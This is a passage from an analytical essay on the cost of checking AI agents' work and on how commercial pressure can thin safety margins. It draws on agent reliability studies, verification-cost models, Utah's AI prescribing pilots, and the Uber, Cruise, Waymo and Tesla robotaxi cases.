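| Chance that an attempt is right | Cost of a missed error | Total with a person checking | Total with the test |
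|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $65 | $15 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $82 | $96 |
| 95% | $100 | $34 | $4 |
| 95% | $1,000 | $35 | $8 |

Having a person check the work is worth the money only where the agent is unreliable and errors are expensive. At p = 0.5, this and the cruder check cost the same when a missed error costs about $800. At p = 0.95, they cost the same when a missed error costs about $7,300, so a more reliable agent lets the firm use the cruder check in more cases.

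A checker that rejects correct work also adds to costs. If a person rejects a fifth of the correct results, the $64 becomes $80. Answer keys can also reject correct work. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, contained errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' confidence in their answers matched the results better, because the faulty keys had marked some right answers as wrong.

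### Succeeding every time

Retrying doesn't help when the first attempt has already sent the email or moved the money. In that case the firm needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed on every attempt at the same task. Two agents that both average 90% success can differ widely on this measure.

| Agent | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 59% of tasks | Over 99.99% of tasks |
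| Always right on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% of tasks | 90% of tasks |

An agent whose failures vary from run to run is cheap to use with a good test, but dangerous without one.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of general assistant jobs that involve browsing the web and handling files. To score consistency on each task, they doubled the share of runs that succeeded, subtracted one and squared the result. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

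All 15 models had low consistency, so agents that could do a task often failed to repeat it, even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Many models also did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Recent models did break fewer rules than older ones.

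An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. This small rise is weaker evidence than the low consistency, because the score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost each time, which many users would not mind. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the absolute scores are out of date.

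Other researchers have proposed stricter ways of reporting. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a repeated task as a success only if every run also leaves the right records and causes no side effects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting minimum acceptable results before testing. Separate minimums seem better for a bank, since a good average could hide an agent's occasional forbidden transfers. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of their overall score for the same reason.

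Five runs are too few to show that an agent meets a strict minimum success rate. An agent that succeeds five times out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Under the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. At the earlier prices, that costs $900 with the automatic test and $9,600 with a person checking.

### Models of cheap work and costly checking

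*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying it. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying is w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent and S is the expert's accumulated experience. That time may be milliseconds for a faulty line of code or years for a bad investment. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the work when the cost of verifying fits its budget.

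| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They predict that the runaway risk zone will grow because computing power expands faster than human experience, which may even shrink. In their model, people gain experience through routine work and lose it at a steady rate. If agents take over half of that work and nothing replaces it, people's experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much.

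Catalini and colleagues' model is purely theoretical, with no estimates from data. Their result depends partly on the assumption that only people can verify well. They allow one AI to check another, but assume that shared errors make this much less safe. Measured correlations between models support the assumption that it is less safe, but not that it is much less safe. The formula also counts the whole wait before a mistake appears as a cost, though the expert may spend only an hour on the check. It therefore measures the cost of liability as much as the cost of checking, and an insurer might carry the liability more cheaply.

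Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a firm whose software gives each task a risk score. The firm sends tasks above a threshold to human reviewers, who have a queue. They show that the firm should send fewer tasks as the queue grows. If the software becomes less reliable, so that the same score means a larger expected loss, the firm should send more, provided the added risk outweighs the added delay.

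No threshold can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose ten tasks arrive each minute and five reviewers can together handle six. Half the tasks need review when the software works normally, and 90% do when it is degraded. If it is degraded a fifth of the time, reviewers receive an average of 5.8 tasks a minute and can keep up. If it is degraded a third of the time, they receive 6.3, and the queue grows until the firm hires more people, turns work away or lets riskier tasks through.

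Wang and Rachev also ran a simulation with parameters they chose, assuming that reviewers never err. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with one that responded to the queue, and 26.05 with one that also responded to reliability. But the fixed threshold left the five reviewers idle more than 95% of the time, which makes it a poor comparison. With the same parameters, always sending the riskiest 40% of tasks to people would cost about 24 (8 in review fees, 2 in delay and 14 in errors). The simulation is therefore little evidence that a changing threshold beats a well-chosen fixed one.

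Of the three models, only Pal and Bhattacharya's uses real records. They let a simulated agent act alone when the records contained at least 50 examples of the situation, the purchase was not too valuable and the next step was not too uncertain. They measured uncertainty in bits, where two bits corresponds to four equally likely next steps. The agent learned from the first 80% of the cases, and the table shows its results on the rest.

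| Uncertainty allowed | Agent's own steps that were right | Cases right with human help | Cases right with no human help | Human decisions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 0.76 human decisions per case, or $3.80 at an assumed $5 per decision, but six more cases in every 100 go wrong. The looser limit therefore saves money only if a wrong case costs less than about $63.

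A few common situations determine how many cases an agent can finish alone. Under the looser limit, the agent could act in 33 more situations, such as recording an invoice. These situations made up only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one of them. About an eighth of the steps in the records were of rare kinds, each occurring fewer than 1,000 times among 1.6 million events.

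The study uses real data but a very simple agent, which always picks the most common next step. It also counts any departure from what the staff did as an error, even one that would have worked. A language model that could read the invoices would probably do better, so the percentages are more useful for understanding the trade-off between labour and errors than for judging what current agents can do.

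### When the original program is the test

Rewriting a program in another language is a long task, but the result is unusually easy to check because engineers can give the old and new programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude, which converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take a person about six months of full-time work, so the engineer must have relied mainly on automatic checks.

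*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a team a year or two. At $200,000 per person per year, a team of five would cost $1 million to $2 million over that time, but the AI bill excludes the wages GitHub still paid.

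Decompilation, which reconstructs readable source code from a finished program, can have an even better check. In the strictest version, hobbyists compile the rebuilt code and compare the result with the original program byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes AI's success at rebuilding video games to this kind of automatic check. An exact match shows that the rebuilt code does what the original did, so nobody has to read the code to confirm it, though the code may still be hard to understand or change.

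Comparing outputs is a weaker check than comparing bytes. Two programs can agree on every input that engineers try and differ on the next one. Knight and Leveson's student programs had all passed 200 tests, yet they later differed on other inputs. A faithful copy also keeps the original's bugs. Even so, these cases fit the theory well. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary automated work once a computer can run it as a test, and its cost then falls with the cost of computing.

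### Utah's prescribing pilot

A prescription has no original to compare with. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes a one-year pilot limited to treatments applied to the skin. Physician review loosens in stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

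- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a review takes three minutes of a physician's time at an assumed $120 an hour, it costs $6, more than a month's revenue from that patient. A physician still reviews every case after the 100th patient, so the labour saving begins only after the 500th. But from the 100th patient on, patients no longer wait for the review, and an error can reach them before anyone checks.

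Five hundred patients are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If physicians found no serious error among them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61% chance of not appearing. At $6 a review, the first 500 cost $3,000. Reviewing 3,000 would cost $18,000 and could lower the upper bound to 0.1%, so the price of physicians' time is a weak reason to stop at 500.

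The stronger defence is the narrow choice of treatments. A wrong skin cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug, so the pilot limits the harm from each failure, much as a robotaxi company does by keeping its cars off freeways. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm that results from the AI's outputs.

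An earlier Utah pilot carries more risk. Its software, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, instead says that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. If the 250 covers the whole pilot, physicians review fewer than two cases per drug in real time, on average.

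Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's software generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions, though Utah has started an independent review. Agreement also shows only that a doctor would have made the same decision from the same information, so both could be wrong if a patient forgot to mention another drug. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution about similar pilots due to follow.

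### Does checking get cheaper as models improve?

The first argument that it does is that better agents need fewer checks, because they need fewer retries and the firm can stop checking altogether once errors become rare enough. A $30 check that catches every error is worth buying only while the expected loss from skipping it, (1 − p) × L, is more than $30. If an error costs $1,000, the firm should stop checking when fewer than 3% of results are wrong. The value of reliability jumps at that point, as it does when a robotaxi company can remove its watcher. Many firms could also replace a person with a cruder test before that point, as the earlier table showed.

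Firms could save more by checking only the doubtful results, but the agent has to identify them. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence they are right about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't help a reviewer choose what to check. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every job is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tenth is wrong. Models have generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse.

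The opposing argument is that each remaining error costs more to find as agents improve. If 1% of results are wrong, a firm that checks every result at $30 each pays $3,000 for every error it finds. At 0.1%, it pays $30,000. Reviewers who almost never see an error also become less likely to notice one. Better agents take on longer jobs as well, so reviewers have more to read. If Catalini and colleagues are right about lost experience, fewer people will be able to review that work well.

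Whether checking gets cheaper as agents improve depends mostly on the kind of work. Where a computer can run the check, as in code rewrites, checking is already cheap and a better agent makes it cheaper. Where mistakes take months to appear, the prediction that costs will rise rests mainly on theory, but rare errors would still seldom turn up in samples. If Nolla's software made a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions and physicians sampled 50 a week, they would come across one about every 20 weeks, or two or three before the pilot ended.

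## How commercial pressure can thin safety margins

If Utah's physicians checked 25 of Nolla's prescriptions a week instead of 50, they would come across a once-in-1,000 error every 40 weeks on average instead of every 20. The savings would start in the first week, but the extra missed errors might go unnoticed for a year. The safety margin would be thinner, but customers would see no change. According to the erosion thesis, competition and investors push companies to keep making cuts like this until someone is hurt.

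### Four ways a margin wears away

Under the earlier cost formula, a company that pays for only half the harm it causes will tolerate twice the failure rate that would be cheapest overall, even if nobody is careless. In the earlier example of a billion-mile system where each nine costs $500 million, stopping at the higher rate saves the company about $150 million and leaves other people with $217 million of harm.

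Rare failures also give little warning. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per 100 million miles, and the company makes a series of cost cuts, each of which doubles the crash rate. The fleet drives 10 million miles after each cut.

| Savings made | Serious crashes | Chance of none in the next 10 million miles | Chance of none since the first saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One per 50 million miles | 82% | 82% |
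| Two | One per 25 million miles | 67% | 55% |
| Three | One per 12.5 million miles | 45% | 25% |

After three cost cuts, the fleet is eight times as dangerous as it was at the start, yet there is a one-in-four chance that nothing has gone wrong. Managers could easily take each period without an incident as proof that the last cut was safe.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how work drifts towards the limit of safe practice as managers push it away from financial failure and staff push it away from overload. He added that backups hide this drift, because breaching one of several safeguards has no visible effect.

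Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a similar process at NASA. Engineers first saw hot gas damage a rubber seal in the space shuttle's boosters in 1981. As the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers gradually accepted a wider range of damage. In January 1986, a seal failed on the 25th flight and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the idea that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The case is therefore better evidence that safety margins shrink when earlier cuts cause no accident than that greed shrinks them.

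Competition can make a company launch earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose two companies are ready to open in a city, and six more months of testing would save each $20 million in losses from failures. If they open at the same time, each earns $100 million before those losses. If one opens first, it earns $150 million and the other earns $50 million. Opening now is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both open now and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had waited. In this invented example, waiting becomes the better choice only if early failures cost each company more than $50 million.

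Finally, companies tend to cut spending on things customers cannot see. Passengers will leave over a dirty seat, but not over a smaller reserve of remote agents. In the earlier queueing example, a company with enough work to keep 100 agents busy needed 119 on duty. Cutting ten of those posts would save about $2.6 million a year at $30 an hour. The share of requests that wait would rise from under 5% to more than a quarter, but if a request takes 90 seconds, the average wait would be only about three seconds. Passengers would hardly notice until a blackout caused hundreds of requests at once.

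### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 350 feet away. At about 44 mph, hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 90 feet. But the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

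With 1.2 seconds left, Uber's software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It began to slow 0.2 seconds before hitting the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In 17 of 20 simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, that system avoided the collision.

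Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then simplified the operator's screen and removed the second person, whose duties included logging events. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard against inattention. Managers could have checked for inattention with the camera inside the car, but they rarely reviewed the footage.

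At an assumed $30 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a second operator costs $60,000 per car. For 200 cars, that is $12 million a year, under 3% of the $457 million that Uber reported in its 2019 share prospectus for 2018 spending on self-driving and related research. Removing the second operator may have been more valuable for the time it saved, because the same staff could then drive twice as many cars.

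The evidence of a commercial motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work until 2017, told the company's chief executive that they were in a race they had to win, according to messages made public in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Shortly after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona while hoping to open a driverless service by the end of 2018. But the NTSB did not find that Uber removed the second operator to save money, and Uber said the second person had not been there for safety. When Uber resumed testing that December, it again put two people in each car.

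### Cruise's crash and the account it gave

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to clear the lane, as it was designed to do after minor crashes.

The dragging itself is poor evidence of cost-cutting. The manoeuvre was meant to keep the car from blocking other road users, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled Cruise vehicles. It was dangerous because Cruise's engineers had not made the car check whether someone was underneath it.

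Cruise's conduct the next day fits the thesis better. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before company representatives met regulators, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Staff played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection made the video hard for some regulators to see. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

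Staying silent kept Cruise's cars in service for at most about three weeks longer. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

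Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. The firm was working for Cruise, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. It said executives were preoccupied with correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the crash. Their worry about the company's reputation was also commercial. Two months before the crash, California had let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and the company was opening in other cities. That November, insiders told the New York Times that Cruise had put speed ahead of safety in its competition with Waymo.

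### Waymo's return to the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than a year of trips with employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. The table combines the company's recall filings with dates from the DMV and the press.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
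| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a review, which leads to freeway restrictions |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving until the causes are found and fixed |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches every car capable of driverless operation |
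| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software; a car tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo from California freeways |
| 17 November | The ban and Waymo's national pause become public |
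| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, including one for closed lanes |

The May restrictions stopped freeway trips for passengers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, SFist (2026) reported. One passenger, Elliot Slade, had been about five minutes into a ride on Highway 101 when the car reached a closure for roadworks. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he said, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The police followed the car.

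In its first recall filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and extra operating procedures but gave no date for them. By the time it amended the filing on 2 July, the cars had the new software and were back on freeways. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported the return of public rides in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon". Gizmodo quoted Waymo's assurance that it was resuming across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

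According to Potter and Sataua, the DMV dated the entry of three cars into a closure near Burlingame to 5 November, but the recall documents that Rivers describes date an entry by three cars to 9 November. These may be one event with a wrong date, or two events, with the earlier one among the eight. The date matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the filing quoted by Wilkins. An entry on 9 November would show that the update was not enough, rather than why Waymo needed it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame entry in the previous week, which fits the later date.

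The traffic-break incident happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where Highway Patrol cars were slowing traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past them before the police blocked it. The DMV cited this incident and the construction entries when it called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard". The order changed Waymo's deployment permit and set no end date. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards.

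Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to a spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, then the only ones able to drive on freeways without a human driver, but the November recall also covered the sixth generation. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a fix.

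### Two readings of the same sequence

On the more charitable reading, Waymo's system for correcting problems worked. In the spring, its committee met the day after each cluster of entries. It gave up freeway rides in May, almost six months before the DMV's order. Waymo then filed a recall, even though the filing listed no injuries. In the autumn, the DMV acted within days of the latest entry, and Waymo stopped freeway rides even where no regulator had told it to. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

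On the harsher reading, Waymo kept returning before it knew that its repairs worked. It had 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November and at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, so the count barely changed after a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen, because the fleet grew in between, but Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage. The lists of entries begin on 1 October, so they don't show whether there were any in August and September.

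A quiet period after the June update would have been weak evidence that it had worked, and could have misled even a careful company. The spring entries occurred on only three of 38 days. At that rate, a fleet with no improvement would have had about a 7% chance of going the 34 days from 25 June to 29 July without an entry. The chance would be higher if Waymo was driving fewer freeway miles during its gradual return, as seems likely.

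Waymo's behaviour in October is harder to defend. In May, it withdrew the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn, it had eight entries over five weeks and responded with a software update, but its cars were still on freeways on 9 November. The autumn entries may have been scattered across cities and looked less alarming one at a time, but Vaughan described this same pattern, in which people come to treat a known fault as routine. The absence of collisions doesn't show that the entries were safe, because eleven entries without a collision are consistent with a risk of up to about 24% per entry, at the 95% confidence level.

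Waymo had little fare revenue at stake. It gives more than 500,000 rides a week. If a tenth of them needed a freeway and brought in $30 each (both figures are invented), a week without freeways would cost $1.5 million. At that rate, waiting another nine weeks in the summer would have cost $13.5 million, less than 1% of the quarterly operating loss of Alphabet's Other Bets. Growth was a stronger motive. Freeways make airport trips practical, and CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) called the halt a setback to the company's push to expand rapidly.

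The filings give the dates of committee meetings but not the arguments made there, so they can't show whether the motive was commercial. Overconfidence in the repair explains the return in July about as well as commercial pressure does. Waymo's school-bus recall looks similar. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were loading children, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether that remedy had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal.

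The DMV and Waymo succeeded in catching the problem before anyone was hurt, but more entries followed the June repair and ended only after a regulator's order. The kinder reading therefore fits what happened in May, but the harsher one better fits the autumn.

### Tesla takes the monitors out

Tesla's decision to remove monitors from its Austin robotaxis is the clearest recent case of a company giving up a safeguard that costs money. In January 2026, Musk announced that some cars were giving rides with no employee on board. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company was starting with a few such cars in a larger fleet that still had monitors, and would raise the share over time. Electrek reported that monitors were now following the unmonitored cars in other Teslas. An employee in a second car costs at least as much as one in the first, so this early stage saved no wages. Tesla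 would save about $2 a mile, at the wage assumed earlier, only when it stopped using the following cars.

The commercial pressure on the timing is publicly documented. In October 2025, Musk told investors he expected to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. The following month, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for him whose targets include a million robotaxis in commercial operation. However, removing the monitors was also the purpose of the programme, and a company that believed its cars were ready would have removed them too.

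Too few crashes have been reported to show whether Tesla's robotaxis were ready. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA under a standing order, and by Electrek's count Tesla had reported 14 from Austin by mid-January 2026. Judging by Tesla's charts, its robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true average could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The early figure for Waymo in San Francisco, one every 71,000 miles, falls inside that range.

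The data have further limits:

- The reports include minor bumps and crashes that another driver caused.
- Tesla marks the descriptions of what happened as confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell who was at fault. Waymo and Zoox leave theirs readable.
- The order does not require companies to report mileage, so outsiders have to estimate the rate.
- Nearly all of those miles had a monitor on board, who may have prevented other crashes.

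The last of these is the most serious, because supervised driving provides little evidence of how the same software performs alone. The first unsupervised miles would provide little evidence either. If removing the monitors doubled the crash rate, Tesla would expect 3.5 crashes in the next 100,000 miles instead of about 1.8, but it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing two or fewer, and so might not notice the increase.

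### What airlines and older industries show

Single cases can't establish how often money affects safety, because people mostly investigate companies that crash, but the airline industry has decades of records for many companies. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profit margin predicted its accidents the following year. Using the earlier year's profits helps rule out the reverse explanation, that accidents reduce profits. Lower profits were associated with more accidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. A margin about five percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 5% lower.

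The effect is modest and not universal. Devra Golbe's 1986 study, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry*, found no significant link between profits and accidents, and in Rose's data the link was weak for the largest airlines. Results from other industries agree with Rose's main finding. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), found that injury rates at American firms rose with debt and after sudden losses of cash, and fell after windfalls. Robotaxi companies are a poor match for these studies because they all lose money and depend on funds from investors or a parent company. Their equivalent of a bad year is probably a shortage of cash or a funder's loss of patience.

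Airline deregulation offered a broader test. In 1978, Congress let American airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, and critics predicted that price competition would lead them to skimp on maintenance. Accident rates continued to fall, and *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992) reviewed the evidence and found no sign that deregulation had made flying less safe. However, aircraft and air traffic control were also improving, so accidents might have fallen faster without the price competition. The experience counts strongly against the idea that competition must ruin safety, but because airline safety rules stayed in force, it is weaker evidence about an industry whose rules are still being written.

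*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) found that airlines ran their engines for longer between overhauls after 1978 but that engine failures did not increase. The airlines may have been overhauling engines more often than necessary, and competition may have ended the unnecessary work. A company that cuts maintenance and sees no failures may also have cut only unnecessary work, or it may belong in the third row of the table of savings above.

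Over several years, Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between lubrications of the screw that moves the tailplane on its MD-83 aircraft, until by 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 flying hours. Each extension probably looked safe based on experience with the one before. In January 2000, the worn threads on one aircraft's screw assembly failed off California, and all 88 people on board died. The NTSB listed the longer intervals, and the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of them, among the contributing causes.

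### What would count against the erosion thesis

The thesis that commercial pressure erodes safety margins is useful only if some observations would weaken it. Otherwise, a supporter can use it to explain almost any event, saying that a company is chasing revenue if it keeps driving and has been caught if it stops.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence of why Waymo returned to freeways in July. If minutes showed that its Safety Board had refused an earlier return, or that the cars had passed a test engineers set for the repair in advance, the July return would look like an honest mistake. Records showing that neither happened would be damaging. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash, so nobody there had the job of making such a refusal.

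A voluntary, costly pause is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure thins safety margins if rivals keep operating and no regulator has intervened. Waymo's withdrawal in May is an example. Its injury record is also evidence against the idea, because it stayed steady as the company expanded into new cities. That record excludes freeways, but it makes a general decline in Waymo's safety unlikely.

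Failures that come from ignorance also weaken the thesis that commercial pressure thins safety margins. Cost-cutting does not explain why Cruise's software misjudged the position of an injured woman. The case against a company is stronger when it knew of a hazard, had a safeguard and removed it, as Uber did when it took the second operator out of its test cars.

Robotaxis have not yet produced nearly enough data to compare companies as Rose did. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in injury crashes between two periods, Waymo would need about 6,000 such crashes in each. At its current crash rate, that means some nine billion miles per period, or more than 40 years of driving at its early-2026 pace. An effect as large as the one Rose found could therefore exist at Waymo without showing up in its crash statistics.

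Closed-lane entries per freeway mile, unsafe answers from remote agents and the length of testing before each release can be measured more often than injuries, so they could show a thinning safety margin before anyone is hurt. If these measures held steady or improved when a rival launched nearby or money ran short, that would be good evidence against the thesis that commercial pressure thins safety margins. The companies already have most of these numbers but publish almost none of them.

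## What pushes back against thinner margins

A company that cuts a safeguard saves money at once, while much of the harm from a rare failure falls on other people. Courts, insurers, regulators and customers can make the company pay for some of that harm. In the earlier formula for the cheapest failure rate, λ* = k / (2.3 × L × M), this raises L, the company's cost per failure. If L doubles, the cheapest failure rate halves.

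### Who pays when nobody is driving

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims against the careless driver, whose insurer pays. If a driverless car is to blame, the claim goes to the company that runs it or the one that built it.

A driverless car has no driver to share liability for a crash, and a case about driver assistance shows how large a driver's share can be. In August 2025, a Miami jury decided a claim over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a young woman. The jury held the driver, who had been looking for his dropped phone, two-thirds responsible. Tesla's third of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

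Companies still don't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose half the people a company harms bring a claim, and those who do recover 80% of their losses. The company then pays for 40% of the harm and will tolerate 2.5 times the failure rate it would accept if it paid for all of it. Punitive damages could close the gap, but courts reserve them for reckless conduct.

Small losses seldom reach a court. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported that Air Canada had to honour a discount its customer-service chatbot had invented, but the passenger won only about C$800, and few people would bring a case for that. A patient whose ambulance was delayed by a stalled robotaxi may have lost far more, but would struggle to prove that the delay caused the harm. When losses are very large, a start-up can't pay out more than its assets and insurance. California requires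 $5 million of cover, which one crash with several severe injuries could exhaust.

Fault rules leave a further gap, because a company normally owes nothing for a crash that another driver causes, even if better software could have avoided it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the insurance institute's study, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, so a driving system can evidently prevent some crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. In *The End of Accidents* (2021), Matthew Wansley argued that automated-vehicle companies should pay for every crash in which their vehicle makes contact, whoever is at fault. That would reward them for avoiding more of these crashes, but it would also charge companies with a safer technology for other people's carelessness.

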